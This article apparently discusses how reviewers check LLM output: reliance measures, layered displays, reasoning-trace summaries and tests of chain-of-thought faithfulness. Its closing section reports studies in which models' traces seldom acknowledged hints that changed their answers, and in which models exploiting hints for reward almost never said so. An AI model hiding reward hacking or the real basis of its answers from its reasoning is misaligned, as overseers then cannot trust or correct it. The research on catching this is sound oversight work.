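# Progressive disclosure, reasoning-trace dashboards and confidence-gated escalation in the review of LLM output

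## What a reviewer of model output has to decide

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text in response to a request. Where a mistake would matter, organisations often have a reviewer check the text before anyone acts on it. The reviewer decides whether to accept, reject or correct each answer. Designers use three interface patterns to try to make this job manageable: progressive disclosure, reasoning-trace dashboards and confidence-gated escalation.

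Caddy, an assistant used at the British charity Citizens Advice, illustrates the reviewer's job. An adviser asks Caddy a client's question about benefits, debt, housing or tax. According to Stanford Law School's description of the tool, Caddy searches only trusted sources, such as the government's website and the charity's own knowledge base, and drafts a reply with links. A supervisor reviews the draft before the adviser sees it, according to the makers' page, *Introducing Caddy*. The supervisor is experienced and can open the links to quickly confirm that a linked page supports a sentence in the draft, but confirming that no other page contains an exception for this particular client means doing the research again while the client waits. A supervisor who did that every time would get little from the tool.

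Each pattern would change what this supervisor sees. Progressive disclosure shows the proposed reply first and the supporting detail only after a click. A reasoning-trace dashboard divides the reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer, into pieces that the supervisor can inspect one at a time. Confidence-gated escalation scores each draft for its chance of being right, releases those above a threshold, and leaves the supervisor only the rest.

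### Four outcomes

Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and that the reviewer either accepts it or does not. Four things can happen.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | A good answer goes through | A good answer is lost or delayed (under-reliance) |
| **Answer is wrong** | An error goes through (over-reliance) | The reviewer catches an error |

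Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance and under-reliance this way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people working with AI advice. They reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Over-reliance is a particular worry with LLMs because their answers are often fluent and convincing even when wrong (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*).

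Two rates summarise the table: the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts, and the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls these the hit rate and the false alarm rate, terms from signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish signal from noise. The second term can be confusing, because a "false alarm" here is an error that the reviewer missed. The catch rate, the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects or corrects, is 100% minus the false alarm rate.

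A different figure, easily confused with these, is "false trust", which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The adviser who receives the accepted answers cares about this share. It depends on the model as well as the reviewer, so if the model starts making more mistakes, false trust rises even when the reviewer behaves exactly as before.

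*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses an alternative scheme based on the person's own first answer. Over-reliance occurs only when someone gives up a right answer for wrong advice. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to right advice has relied on the AI correctly, and the other two outcomes cover people who keep their first answer, rightly or wrongly. This scheme isolates the influence of the advice, which the simple table cannot do because a person who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it already. But it needs a first answer for comparison, and the Caddy supervisor usually has none, having read the question and the draft together. For most review work, people can fill in only the simple table.

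### Trust and reliance

How a reviewer feels about a system is separate from what they do with its answers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that long predates LLMs and draws on cases such as autopilots and ship navigation, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, a distinction later researchers still use. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Conversely, a supervisor in an advice centre who has a low opinion of the tool might still approve a draft because the queue is growing.

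Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare a study that measured trust with a survey scale and another that measured it by the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine. Only the survey measures an attitude. People may not act on the trust they report, or may follow a machine they do not trust, so it can be a mistake to infer one from the other.

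Neither measure takes account of whether the answer was right, which is a further problem when judging a display. A finding that a display "increases trust" provides no data for any of the four cells of the table.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence in an answer can be a reviewer's own judgment or a score from software. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers rated at 80% should be right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence.

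A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still have no power to discriminate between right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and scores every answer 0.6. A supervisor who correctly believes that four in five drafts are fine is in the same position if they apply that estimate equally to every draft, because they know how many drafts contain errors but not which ones.

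Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use a standard measure for each property. For calibration they sort *N* answers into bins by confidence and compare, in each bin *B*, the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *N*) × |average confidence in *B* − share right in *B*|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is zero when calibration is perfect. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination, as the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

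When the only data are acceptances and rejections, both calibration and discrimination can still be estimated roughly. For calibration, reviewers' overall acceptance rate can be compared with the share of answers that were right. For discrimination, the 'wrong answer' acceptance rate can be subtracted from the 'right answer' acceptance rate. A reviewer who accepted 80% of the drafts at random, in a batch where 80% were right, would pass the calibration check but score about zero on discrimination.

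Accepted errors can have two causes. The reviewer may be unable to see the difference between right and wrong answers, or may see it well enough and demand very little evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory gives each cause its own number. In the version that Benk and Miller (2026) set out in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, with *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false alarm rate, and *z* for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

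- sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- threshold, or criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

When a reviewer is deciding whether to accept an answer, a negative *c* means that they lean towards accepting. Benk and Miller illustrate the danger with two forensic analysts who identify the same suspect, one by agreeing with a system's recommendation and the other by exploring the evidence without one. Both are right this time, but the first may be using a lower standard of proof, and their shared result would not show this.

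### A worked example

Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the reviewer accepts 75% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then accepts 60 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, for a total of 70 correct judgements.

With a new display, acceptance rises to 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The reviewer now accepts 76 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, making 80 correct judgements. By accuracy alone, this is an improvement of ten points.

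Yet the number of errors that get through has risen from 10 to 16, and the catch rate has dropped from 50% to 20%. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers has shrunk from 25 points to 15, so discrimination has fallen by this measure. Accuracy has improved only because the reviewer now accepts 16 more right answers, which outweigh the 6 extra errors. A reviewer who approved all 100 answers unread would also have made 80 correct judgements.

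The result also depends on how many of the answers were right to begin with. If *p* is the share of right answers, then

share of correct judgements = *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)

The new display adds 0.20 to *H* and 0.30 to *F*, so it changes accuracy by 0.20*p* − 0.30(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0.6. The display therefore appears to help when more than 60% of answers are right and to do harm when fewer are, even though the reviewer's two acceptance rates do not vary with *p*.

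| Right answers in 100 | Correct judgements, old display | Correct judgements, new display | Correct judgements if the reviewer accepts everything | Accepted errors, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.5 | 57.5 | 50 | 25 and 40 |
| 60 | 65 | 65 | 60 | 20 and 32 |
| 80 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 10 and 16 |
| 95 | 73.75 | 91.25 | 95 | 2.5 and 4 |

Accepted errors go up in every row, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a display helps a reviewer. When a model is mostly reliable, almost anything that makes people accept its output more often will raise accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* makes the general point that taking more advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt it when the person is more accurate.

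This doesn't prove that the new display is bad, because that depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the row with 80 right answers, reviewers using the new display wrongly reject 16 fewer answers but accept 6 more errors. The new display is therefore better as long as accepting an error is less than about 2.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right answer. That may well be true of suggested wording in a routine email, but it almost certainly isn't true of advice on whether a tenant can be evicted.

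The shrinking gap doesn't establish that the reviewer has become worse at telling right from wrong. On the same data, the formulas above show *d*′, another measure of discrimination, rising from 0.67 to 0.80, while *c* moves from −0.34 to −1.24. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Each measure assumes that the evidence for right and wrong cases is distributed in a certain way, and if that assumption is false, a mere change in leniency can look like a change in discrimination. Levi, Danino and colleagues study recognition memory, but they expect the problem to affect other tasks in which people give a yes-or-no judgement on one item at a time. They recommend collecting graded confidence ratings, which yield several pairs of rates per person instead of one. From the single pair in the example,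 we can safely conclude that the reviewer has become far more lenient, but we can't tell whether their ability to spot errors has changed.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, have a more basic objection, which is that counting every accepted error as over-reliance leads to contradictions. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet researchers often find that most of their mistakes are accepted errors, which the usual definition calls relying too much. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the rate for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They distinguish the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the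 wrong cases.

The objection is fair. A reviewer who knows that a model is nearly always right and sees nothing wrong in a draft may be reasonable to accept it, and will sometimes accept an error. But the method again requires the reviewer's own first answer, along with a model of the ideal decision-maker, and few review teams have either. Over-reliance in the simple sense is still a usable count of errors let through, provided nobody treats it as a measure of the reviewer's judgment.

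The share of wrong answers matters most when someone applies a study's result to a workplace. Palod and colleagues showed people equal numbers of right and wrong answers because, with a near-perfect model, people who trust everything are right most of the time and every display seems to work. With an even split, accuracy also depends only on the gap between the two acceptance rates, so accepting more answers raises it only if the gap widens. However, the accuracy figure from such a study does not apply to a workplace where 95 answers in 100 are right. The two acceptance rates transfer better, because a reader can put them into the formula with a different *p*.

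Catch rates measured in studies may not apply in the workplace. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that people use an AI system less after seeing it make more errors. People searching for targets such as weapons in baggage also miss a larger share of them when targets are rare, an effect that *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes as stubborn. If both tendencies hold for reviewers of LLM output, a catch rate from a study in which half the answers were wrong will overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch in a workplace where one answer in twenty is wrong.

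## Progressive disclosure, or the answer first and the detail on request

Designers used progressive disclosure for the controls of ordinary software long before they applied it to language model output. The classic evidence for it dates from 1984, when John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM disabled some functions of a commercial word processor for new users. They chose functions that beginners seldom need but often select by accident. A beginner who picked one from the menu saw a polite message saying that it was not available.

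In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers reported that people learned more efficiently with the restricted program in two experiments, one on learning by doing and the other on learning by the book. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen writes in *Progressive Disclosure* (July 2026) that, in their best-known study, beginners with the restricted program learned to type a letter faster and scored higher on a comprehension test afterwards. Those with the full program spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the restrictions made impossible.

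Nielsen has recommended progressive disclosure since at least 2006, when his column Alertbox defined it as deferring advanced or rarely used features to a secondary screen. His 2026 definition is much the same. The hidden features remain one click away, whereas Carroll and Carrithers had blocked such features altogether. Nielsen's main rules are to choose what to hide using data on how often people use it, to stop at two levels, to label each control with what it reveals, and never to hide information that a decision depends on.

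Nielsen bases part of his case on Hick's law, a 1952 finding that the time a person takes to choose among *n* equally likely options grows with log₂(*n* + 1). Cutting a menu from 30 options to 3 reduces the logarithm from about 5 to 2, or by 60%. He adds that the whole task speeds up by less, because the law covers only the time spent choosing.

### From hiding controls to hiding parts of an answer

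One reason to put the answer first is that clutter seems to go with worse work. Hick's law is a weaker reason, because a supervisor reading a drafted reply is not choosing from a menu. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 34 finance professionals who used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with a complex valuation. From the transcripts, they estimated the difficulty of the task itself and the extra difficulty caused by how information was presented. Both were associated with lower-quality work, but the association was about three times as strong for the extra difficulty. The strongest predictor of decline was the model switching to another part of the task unprompted. These are correlations, and the study did not test a layered display, but they give some reason to think that unrequested material makes an answer harder to use well.

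Hiding part of an answer differs from hiding a control. A writer who needs a footnote will look for the command, but a reviewer who needs to see a caveat usually doesn't know it exists. Hiding a dangerous function also prevents mistakes in using it, while hiding evidence prevents no mistake in the answer and may stop someone from noticing one.

Nielsen's rule about frequency also works poorly for reviewing LLM output. A designer can move a rarely used command into a submenu with little loss. But suppose the source behind an answer contradicts it in one case out of fifty. Reviewers who open the source will find nothing wrong the other 49 times, and usage data may well show that they have stopped opening it. The frequency rule would then put the source on the second layer, even though reviewers are there to catch the one case where it contradicts the answer.

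### The parts of a layered answer

Suppose an adviser asks an assistant such as Caddy whether a client can still challenge a benefits decision. The draft reply is that the deadline has passed. The linked page gives the same deadline but, further down, allows late challenges in some circumstances. A layered display could divide this draft into five parts.

The verdict, that the client is out of time, takes a sentence or two. The adviser will act on it. A supervisor can judge it at once if they already know the rules, but otherwise can only judge whether it sounds plausible.

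The main reasons come next, perhaps the date of the decision and the length of the time limit. They let the supervisor catch a wrong date or a miscounted month, but they would not expose the missing exception, because both reasons are true.

The sources are the pages or passages the draft relies on. In this example, only the sources contain the exception needed to correct the error, and the supervisor will find it only by reading past the sentence that supports the verdict. A display that quoted only that sentence would speed up checking but make the exception harder to find.

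The reasoning trace might show that the model considered late challenges and dismissed them, or it might contain no mention of them. The trace can be much longer than the reply, and it may not show what actually determined the answer.

The full log records the searches the software ran, the pages it retrieved, and any errors. A supervisor could learn from it that a search for exceptions returned nothing, or that the software never ran one. The log is useful for finding out afterwards how a mistake happened, but reading it takes too long for most live decisions.

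Nielsen puts the verdict on the first layer and everything else behind controls on a single second layer, rather than spreading these parts over five successive levels. He makes one partial exception, in an example about whether to redesign a website, where he keeps the three strongest reasons with the verdict. For agents, models that take actions to carry out tasks, he adapts the division to what the software can do and how long it runs.

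| | An answer | An agent that takes actions | A run lasting hours or days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First layer** | The verdict in one short paragraph, with the strongest reasons | The outcome, and any action awaiting approval, such as spending money, emailing someone or deleting files | Before the start, the expected time, a cost limit and what the agent will not do; on the user's return, what it decided, what it spent and what it needs |
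| **On request** | The reasoning trace, sources, tables, code and caveats about confidence | The step-by-step record | The full record of activity |

For long runs, Nielsen also divides information by time. The agent interrupts the user only when it is blocked or needs a decision, and it collects less important updates in a digest. Progress reports describe findings, such as a hypothesis abandoned after 50 papers, instead of counting downloads. Partial results appear early with a label such as "preliminary, based on 40% of sources", and the user can stop the run and keep them. The design passes his test if someone returning to the task can take in its status, cost and pending decisions in 30 seconds.

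Nielsen notes that on a week-long run no designer can arrange every message in advance, so the agent decides what to report now and what to leave in the record. He proposes giving the agent the design rules as instructions, including one against hiding bad news. That helps only with bad news the agent has recognised. If it misread a document on the second day, its summary will probably repeat the misreading, and the reviewer will get a clear, well-ordered account of the wrong conclusion.

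### Whether uncertainty can wait for a click

Nielsen advises designers to show the answer and disclose "the error bars on request", with caveats about confidence one tap deeper. In the same article, he insists that decision-critical information, including risks, always be on the first layer. The two rules are compatible for many users. For example, someone wondering whether to redesign a website may want a recommendation, and will probably ask a designer before spending any money.

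For a reviewer, they conflict. The reviewer must decide whether to accept the answer, and the chance that it is wrong bears most directly on that decision. Under Nielsen's stricter rule, uncertainty should therefore be visible from the start.

Not every caveat belongs in the first layer. A note under every draft that AI can make mistakes doesn't help a supervisor choose which drafts to check, just as a confidence score of 0.6 on every answer wouldn't. A warning belongs in the first layer if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, or if it names a condition that would reverse the verdict. "Late challenges are sometimes allowed, and the client's reasons are not known" meets the second test, because a supervisor who reads it knows that the verdict may not hold and what to ask the adviser.

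Nielsen also suggests checking whether a first-time user can complete the most important task without opening anything. The verdict is enough if the task is to get an answer, but if the task is to approve one, the first layer must also include whatever the reviewer would need to disagree. In the benefits example, that is the passage about late challenges.

### What simple displays hide

Layered explanations for AI systems predate today's chatbots. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, arrived at the idea after two studies of the E-meter, a web page that rated the mood of whatever a person typed. The E-meter was far simpler than an LLM: it looked up each word in a list of 600, added the positive and negative weights, and moved a gauge. Its ratings were off by about 16 points on average on a scale of 0 to 100.

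In the first study, 74 people used two versions of the program. One showed only the gauge. The other also coloured each word to show how the program had scored it. Before using either version, people watched simulations of both and expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate (rated 4.57 against 4.24). After using each version to write about an emotional experience, they rated the two as equally accurate and trustworthy, and exactly half preferred each.

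Thirteen people who preferred the plain gauge called the coloured words distracting, although scores on a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. More troubling, nearly a quarter of those who chose the gauge believed that it considered the whole context of their writing, when both versions ran the same word-by-word calculation. People using the coloured version could see individual mistakes that the gauge alone would have hidden. One had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated" and could not overlook that the program had marked it as unimportant.

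Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students, half of whom saw the coloured words only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student, after seeing the colours, pressed the button again to try to get more detail. This gave the researchers the idea of a sequence in which the first press would show a sentence about the method, the next a few influential words, and later ones the remaining words and details of the training data. They concluded that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, including feedback that hides possible errors, while they form a rough idea of how the system works.

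That conclusion makes sense for the problem they were studying, which was how to explain a system without confusing people or putting them off. A fault in the detail also doesn't always make the result wrong. Several students objected that the program treated the word "I" as slightly negative, but Springer and Whittaker point out that people in low moods do use "I" more. A reviewer who sees every intermediate step may likewise reject a good answer over something harmless.

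But a reviewer's job is to find errors, and a display that conceals them makes that harder. Hiding detail is a bigger problem for reviewers of LLM output than for E-meter users, who knew how they had felt and could recognise a wrong reading on the gauge without any detail. The supervisor who doesn't know the rule on late challenges has no such independent check, and loses the best evidence available when the source is hidden.

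Springer (2019), in *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, later tested how much people relied on that independent check. He assigned 41 people to one version or the other and measured the gap between the E-meter's rating of their text and their own. Among people who saw only the gauge, the larger the gap, the less accurate they thought the program was (correlation −0.90). They judged the program by whether it agreed with them. Among those who saw coloured words, the correlation was −0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero. The detail lowered perceived accuracy for people whose expectations the gauge had met and raised it for people whom the gauge had surprised.

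In another experiment with 53 people, the program displayed the coloured words automatically at three points in each of two writing tasks and recorded how long people looked. They looked longer when the rating had surprised them, by about 7% for each step on a four-point scale and 23% at the top of the scale. They looked for less time on repeated viewings, probably because they had learned how the program worked. Springer takes these results to suggest offering an explanation early on and when the system does something unexpected.

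The same results are a warning for review. A wrong answer that surprises the reviewer is already somewhat suspect. Wrong answers that match what the reviewer expected are more dangerous, and people paid the least attention to the detail when an answer matched their expectations. Springer writes that hiding complexity may suit consumer applications, but that doctors should perhaps be led to question a system's prediction instead of deferring to it.

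These experiments measured perceived accuracy, trust, understanding and viewing time. Participants were not asked to accept or reject anything, so the experiments provide no catch rate for either version.

### Whether layers make detail easier to use

Progressive disclosure risks leaving the hidden detail unread, so to be justified it should at least make reading easier for those who open it. Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt tested this with explanations of the training data that developers used to build an AI system. Their study had 32 participants and compared four versions of the explanation: a summary or a detailed text, each with or without progressive disclosure.

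*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports in its abstract that detailed text increased perceived trust, fairness and understanding. Participants preferred the detailed text even though it took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce that effort, but it did improve people's sense of having learned something.

Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), describes what appears to be the same study very differently, and not all of its claims can be reconciled with the abstract. It reports that the detailed text with progressive disclosure produced the best critiques of the AI system and took no more effort than the summaries, and that users preferred the summaries. It also reports that each person was randomly assigned to one of the four versions. That would leave about eight people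 per version, far too few to establish that progressive disclosure helps with long texts but not with short ones.

The abstract deserves more weight because both researchers put their names to it and it agrees with their separate workshop paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. There, Anik and Bunt (2026) again report that progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce effort and had no meaningful effect on trust or perceived understanding. Effort was moderate to begin with, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale even for the detailed text, so there was not much to reduce.

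The workshop paper also weakens any claim about better critiques. The researchers had judged the accuracy of participants' lists of the system's strengths and weaknesses. They now call this a limited proxy for understanding, because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same text. They also noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and skipped others, perhaps looking for support for a first impression. Feeling better informed after reading this way is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch an error.

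### An experiment with reasoning on demand

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, studied a situation closer to a reviewer's. They asked 68 people to read an LLM's answers to factual questions and accept or reject each one. Each answer came with a step-by-step justification, which the researchers call a rationale. They had prepared the rationales in advance with a model's help, so these were not live reasoning traces.

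One group of 23 people saw the rationale together with the answer, a second group of 22 saw it after a short delay, and a third group of 23 saw it only if they pressed a button to show the thinking steps. Each person saw six answers, one for each combination of rationale and certainty cue. The rationale was either correct or deliberately flawed, and it ended with a sentence expressing confidence in the reasoning, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

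| What people saw | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Confident cue | 96% |
| No cue | 91% |
| Doubtful cue | 84% |
| Correct rationale | 94% |
| Flawed rationale | 86% |
| Rationale shown at once | 89% |
| Rationale shown after a delay | 95% |
| Rationale shown on demand | 88% |

The cue and the quality of the rationale both had significant effects on acceptance, trust and people's confidence in their decisions. The format had no significant effect on any of these.

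The researchers attached each cue equally often to correct and flawed rationales, so the cues carried no information and an ideal reviewer would have ignored them. Yet the difference between the confident and the doubtful sentence was 12 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the difference between sound and flawed reasoning. This complicates the case for moving uncertainty to the first layer, because people respond to it there whether or not it is warranted. A designer who displays a model's own expressions of confidence without checking them may make reviewers more lenient on some answers and stricter on others at random.

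The experiment provides less evidence about catching errors, because all the answers seem to have been right. Sun and colleagues took questions and answers from a fact-checking dataset and altered only the rationale. In their published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer is no. The flawed rationale begins by placing Miami in California but still ends with the right answer. If the goal was to accept right answers, every rejection was therefore a mistake, and the drop from 94% to 86% means that more right answers were rejected.

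It can be sensible to reject an answer because its stated reasoning is wrong, and people who knew where Miami is could sensibly accept the answer despite the reasoning. The acceptance rate doesn't show what either group would have done with a wrong answer. The study covers only the top row of the table of four outcomes and gives no catch rate for any format.

The lack of a significant difference also does not mean that the formats are equivalent. Sun and colleagues calculated that 48 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect. That may be true for the cues and the rationales, since every participant saw all versions of them, but the formats were compared between separate groups, which usually requires many more people. Judging from the variation between individuals in the published figures, a comparison of two groups of 23 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of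 about 15 percentage points. To be detected reliably, an effect of format would have had to be larger than the effect of the certainty cues. The observed difference between showing the rationale at once and showing it on demand was one point, but the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 9 points in one direction or 11 in the other.

The procedure may also have reduced the difference between the formats. After each answer, participants had to say whether the rationale was correct and consistent with the answer. Those in the on-demand group would soon have learned to open the rationale, since they couldn't answer the question otherwise. The experiment also had no group without a rationale, so it can't show whether people do better or worse with the answer alone.

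In their written comments, participants asked for something like progressive disclosure. Some wanted a summary of the thinking with the full version available, and others wanted separate steps so they could find where an answer went wrong. Sun and colleagues recommend showing a summary by default and expanding it on demand, but they warn against designs that encourage people to skim and accept. They base this recommendation on the comments, because they tested only a button that showed or hid the whole rationale.

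### The reviewer who never opens the second layer

A reviewer who doesn't open the further detail judges only the first layer, however much evidence the other layers contain. In the benefits example, the supervisor would approve a fluent verdict with two true reasons, and the record would show that a person had checked it.

How often this happens is an open question. Sun and colleagues do not report how many people in the on-demand group pressed the button, or how often. Springer's program displayed the detail automatically, so his data measure how long people looked at it, not whether they chose to. Anik and Bunt observed selective reading but give no rate. A figure from live review work would be more valuable than one from any of these studies, because a paid participant with six answers to judge has more time for each one than a supervisor with a queue.

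How many errors reviewers catch depends on how often they open the detail and which answers they open, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 30 of 100 wrong answers look odd on the first layer and 70 look fine, and that a reviewer catches 60% of errors when they read the detail and none when they don't. If they open everything, they catch 60 errors. If they open all of the odd-looking answers and a tenth of the others, they open 37 and catch about 22. Most of the missed errors are in the 63 answers they never opened, and better explanations on the second layer wouldn't help them catch those.

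Ordinary usability tests can miss this problem. Nielsen recommends checking that five experienced users can reach the second layer in seconds, which shows that they can find it when asked. A review team also needs to know whether its reviewers open that layer without being asked. Counting clicks would be a start, but reviewers can click without reading. A more direct test is to plant some drafts whose errors are visible only in the sources or the trace, and count how many the reviewers reject.

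## What a reasoning trace is and how far it can be believed

A supervisor who opens the second layer of a drafted reply may find text labelled "reasoning" or "thinking". Its value as evidence depends on how the software produced it, and products use those labels for more than one kind of text.

### How a model produces a trace and then an answer

An LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the text so far, including the user's request. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to generate a reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, before its answer. The answer depends on the trace at least in the sense that the model computes the answer from text that includes the trace.

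The blog post *what is reasoning* shows that OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, generate a marker for an "analysis" channel, then their working, then a marker for a "final" channel, then the answer. Ordinary software reads the markers and sends the working and the answer to different places.

A model that answers at once has to get everything right on the first attempt. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes how a model can use a trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon what fails. Every later step can also use a number written in the trace.

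Developers strengthen this habit with reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the model attempts many problems with known answers, software checks its final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct ones. The reward does not depend on whether the trace shows a reader how the model reached its answer. Google's *Gemini thinking* similarly describes the models' full thoughts as a way to improve the response, and the summaries they then output as a way to give people some insight into those thoughts. Developers can also reward readable traces, but a readable trace can still leave out what determined the answer.

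### Three texts that go by the name of reasoning

Suppose an adviser asks a model for the last day on which a client can challenge a decision. The letter is dated 20 February 2026, and the rule allows 28 days from that date. The model answers 20 March. Here are three texts the supervisor might see beside that answer.

| Text | Invented example |
|---|---|
| **Raw trace** | 28 days from 20 Feb. In a leap year that's 19 March. 2026 isn't a leap year, so 8 days left in Feb, then 20 more: 20 March. Does the day of the letter count? Then it's 19 March. The page doesn't say. Usually it doesn't count. 20 March. |
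| **Trace summary** | I checked the length of February 2026 and counted 28 days from the date of the letter, reaching 20 March. |
| **Post-hoc explanation** | February 2026 has 28 days, so a 28-day period starting from 20 February ends on the same date in March. |

The summary is accurate, but it omits what the supervisor most needs to check, which is whether the day of the letter counts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of loss in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They also point out that even the raw trace is not the model's internal computation itself, which consists of numbers.

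A post-hoc explanation starts from the answer and works back to reasons. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) generated such explanations for an experiment by giving the model the answer and telling it to "provide a clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning that leads to this answer". Given 19 March as the answer, a model could follow the same instruction by counting the day of the letter as day one.

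### What the products show

Most users of the leading commercial models never see a raw trace. The makers' developer guides describe what an application receives through an API, the interface that connects it to the model.

| Model | Most detailed text available | What the reader or developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning models, including GPT-6.2, through the API | Summary | No summary unless the developer requests one |
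| ChatGPT | Summary | Typically a drop-down that the reader can expand |
| Claude, through the API | Summary | On recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, no summary unless the developer requests one |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3, through the API | Summary | No summary unless the developer requests one |
| DeepSeek R1 and V4, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and other open-weight models | Raw trace | The full text, for whoever runs the model |
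| gpt-oss | Raw trace | The full text for the developer, whom OpenAI advises not to show it to users |

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT's drop-down, which is a case of progressive disclosure but shows a rewritten version of the reasoning trace. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot easily hide the trace.

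The makers give few reasons for withholding the raw text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* justifies keeping it from end users on the grounds that it might contain harmful content or reveal instructions the developer meant to keep private. In ChatGPT, a second model reviews the material and blocks anything harmful. Anthropic mentions "preventing misuse" without saying what kind. It adds that leaving out the summary lets the answer start sooner, and that some of its models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

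One form of misuse is distillation, which is training a rival model on another model's output. OpenAI cites distillation when explaining why its service drops stored reasoning if a conversation moves to another model family or organisation. It doesn't mention distillation when it says it doesn't expose the raw text. *Gemini thinking* gives no reason for withholding the raw text. Google's guide to Firebase, its app-building platform, says developers can view the full thinking process in two of its testing tools, so some developers may be able to read more than their users can.

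A different model writes the summaries of Claude's thinking that a reviewer reads. Anthropic says they preserve the key ideas but cites no measurement. Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) states that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and that summaries began with the Claude 4 models. The best-known test of whether traces are faithful used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

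### How researchers test faithfulness

A trace is faithful to the extent that it reports what determined the answer. Researchers can seldom check this directly, because a model's internal computation is hard to interpret, so they look for behaviour that doesn't fit the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists several signs, such as a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. It found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than ordinary ones, but not entirely faithful.

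The most common test plants a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep those that it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a colleague thinks the deadline is 25 March".
3. Count the answers that change to the hinted one.
4. Have another LLM judge whether each of those traces acknowledges the hint's influence.

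faithfulness score = (changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all answers changed to the hinted one)

*CRoS* uses open-ended questions because a model choosing among four options could land on the hinted answer by chance.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this type of test with multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit the hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time.

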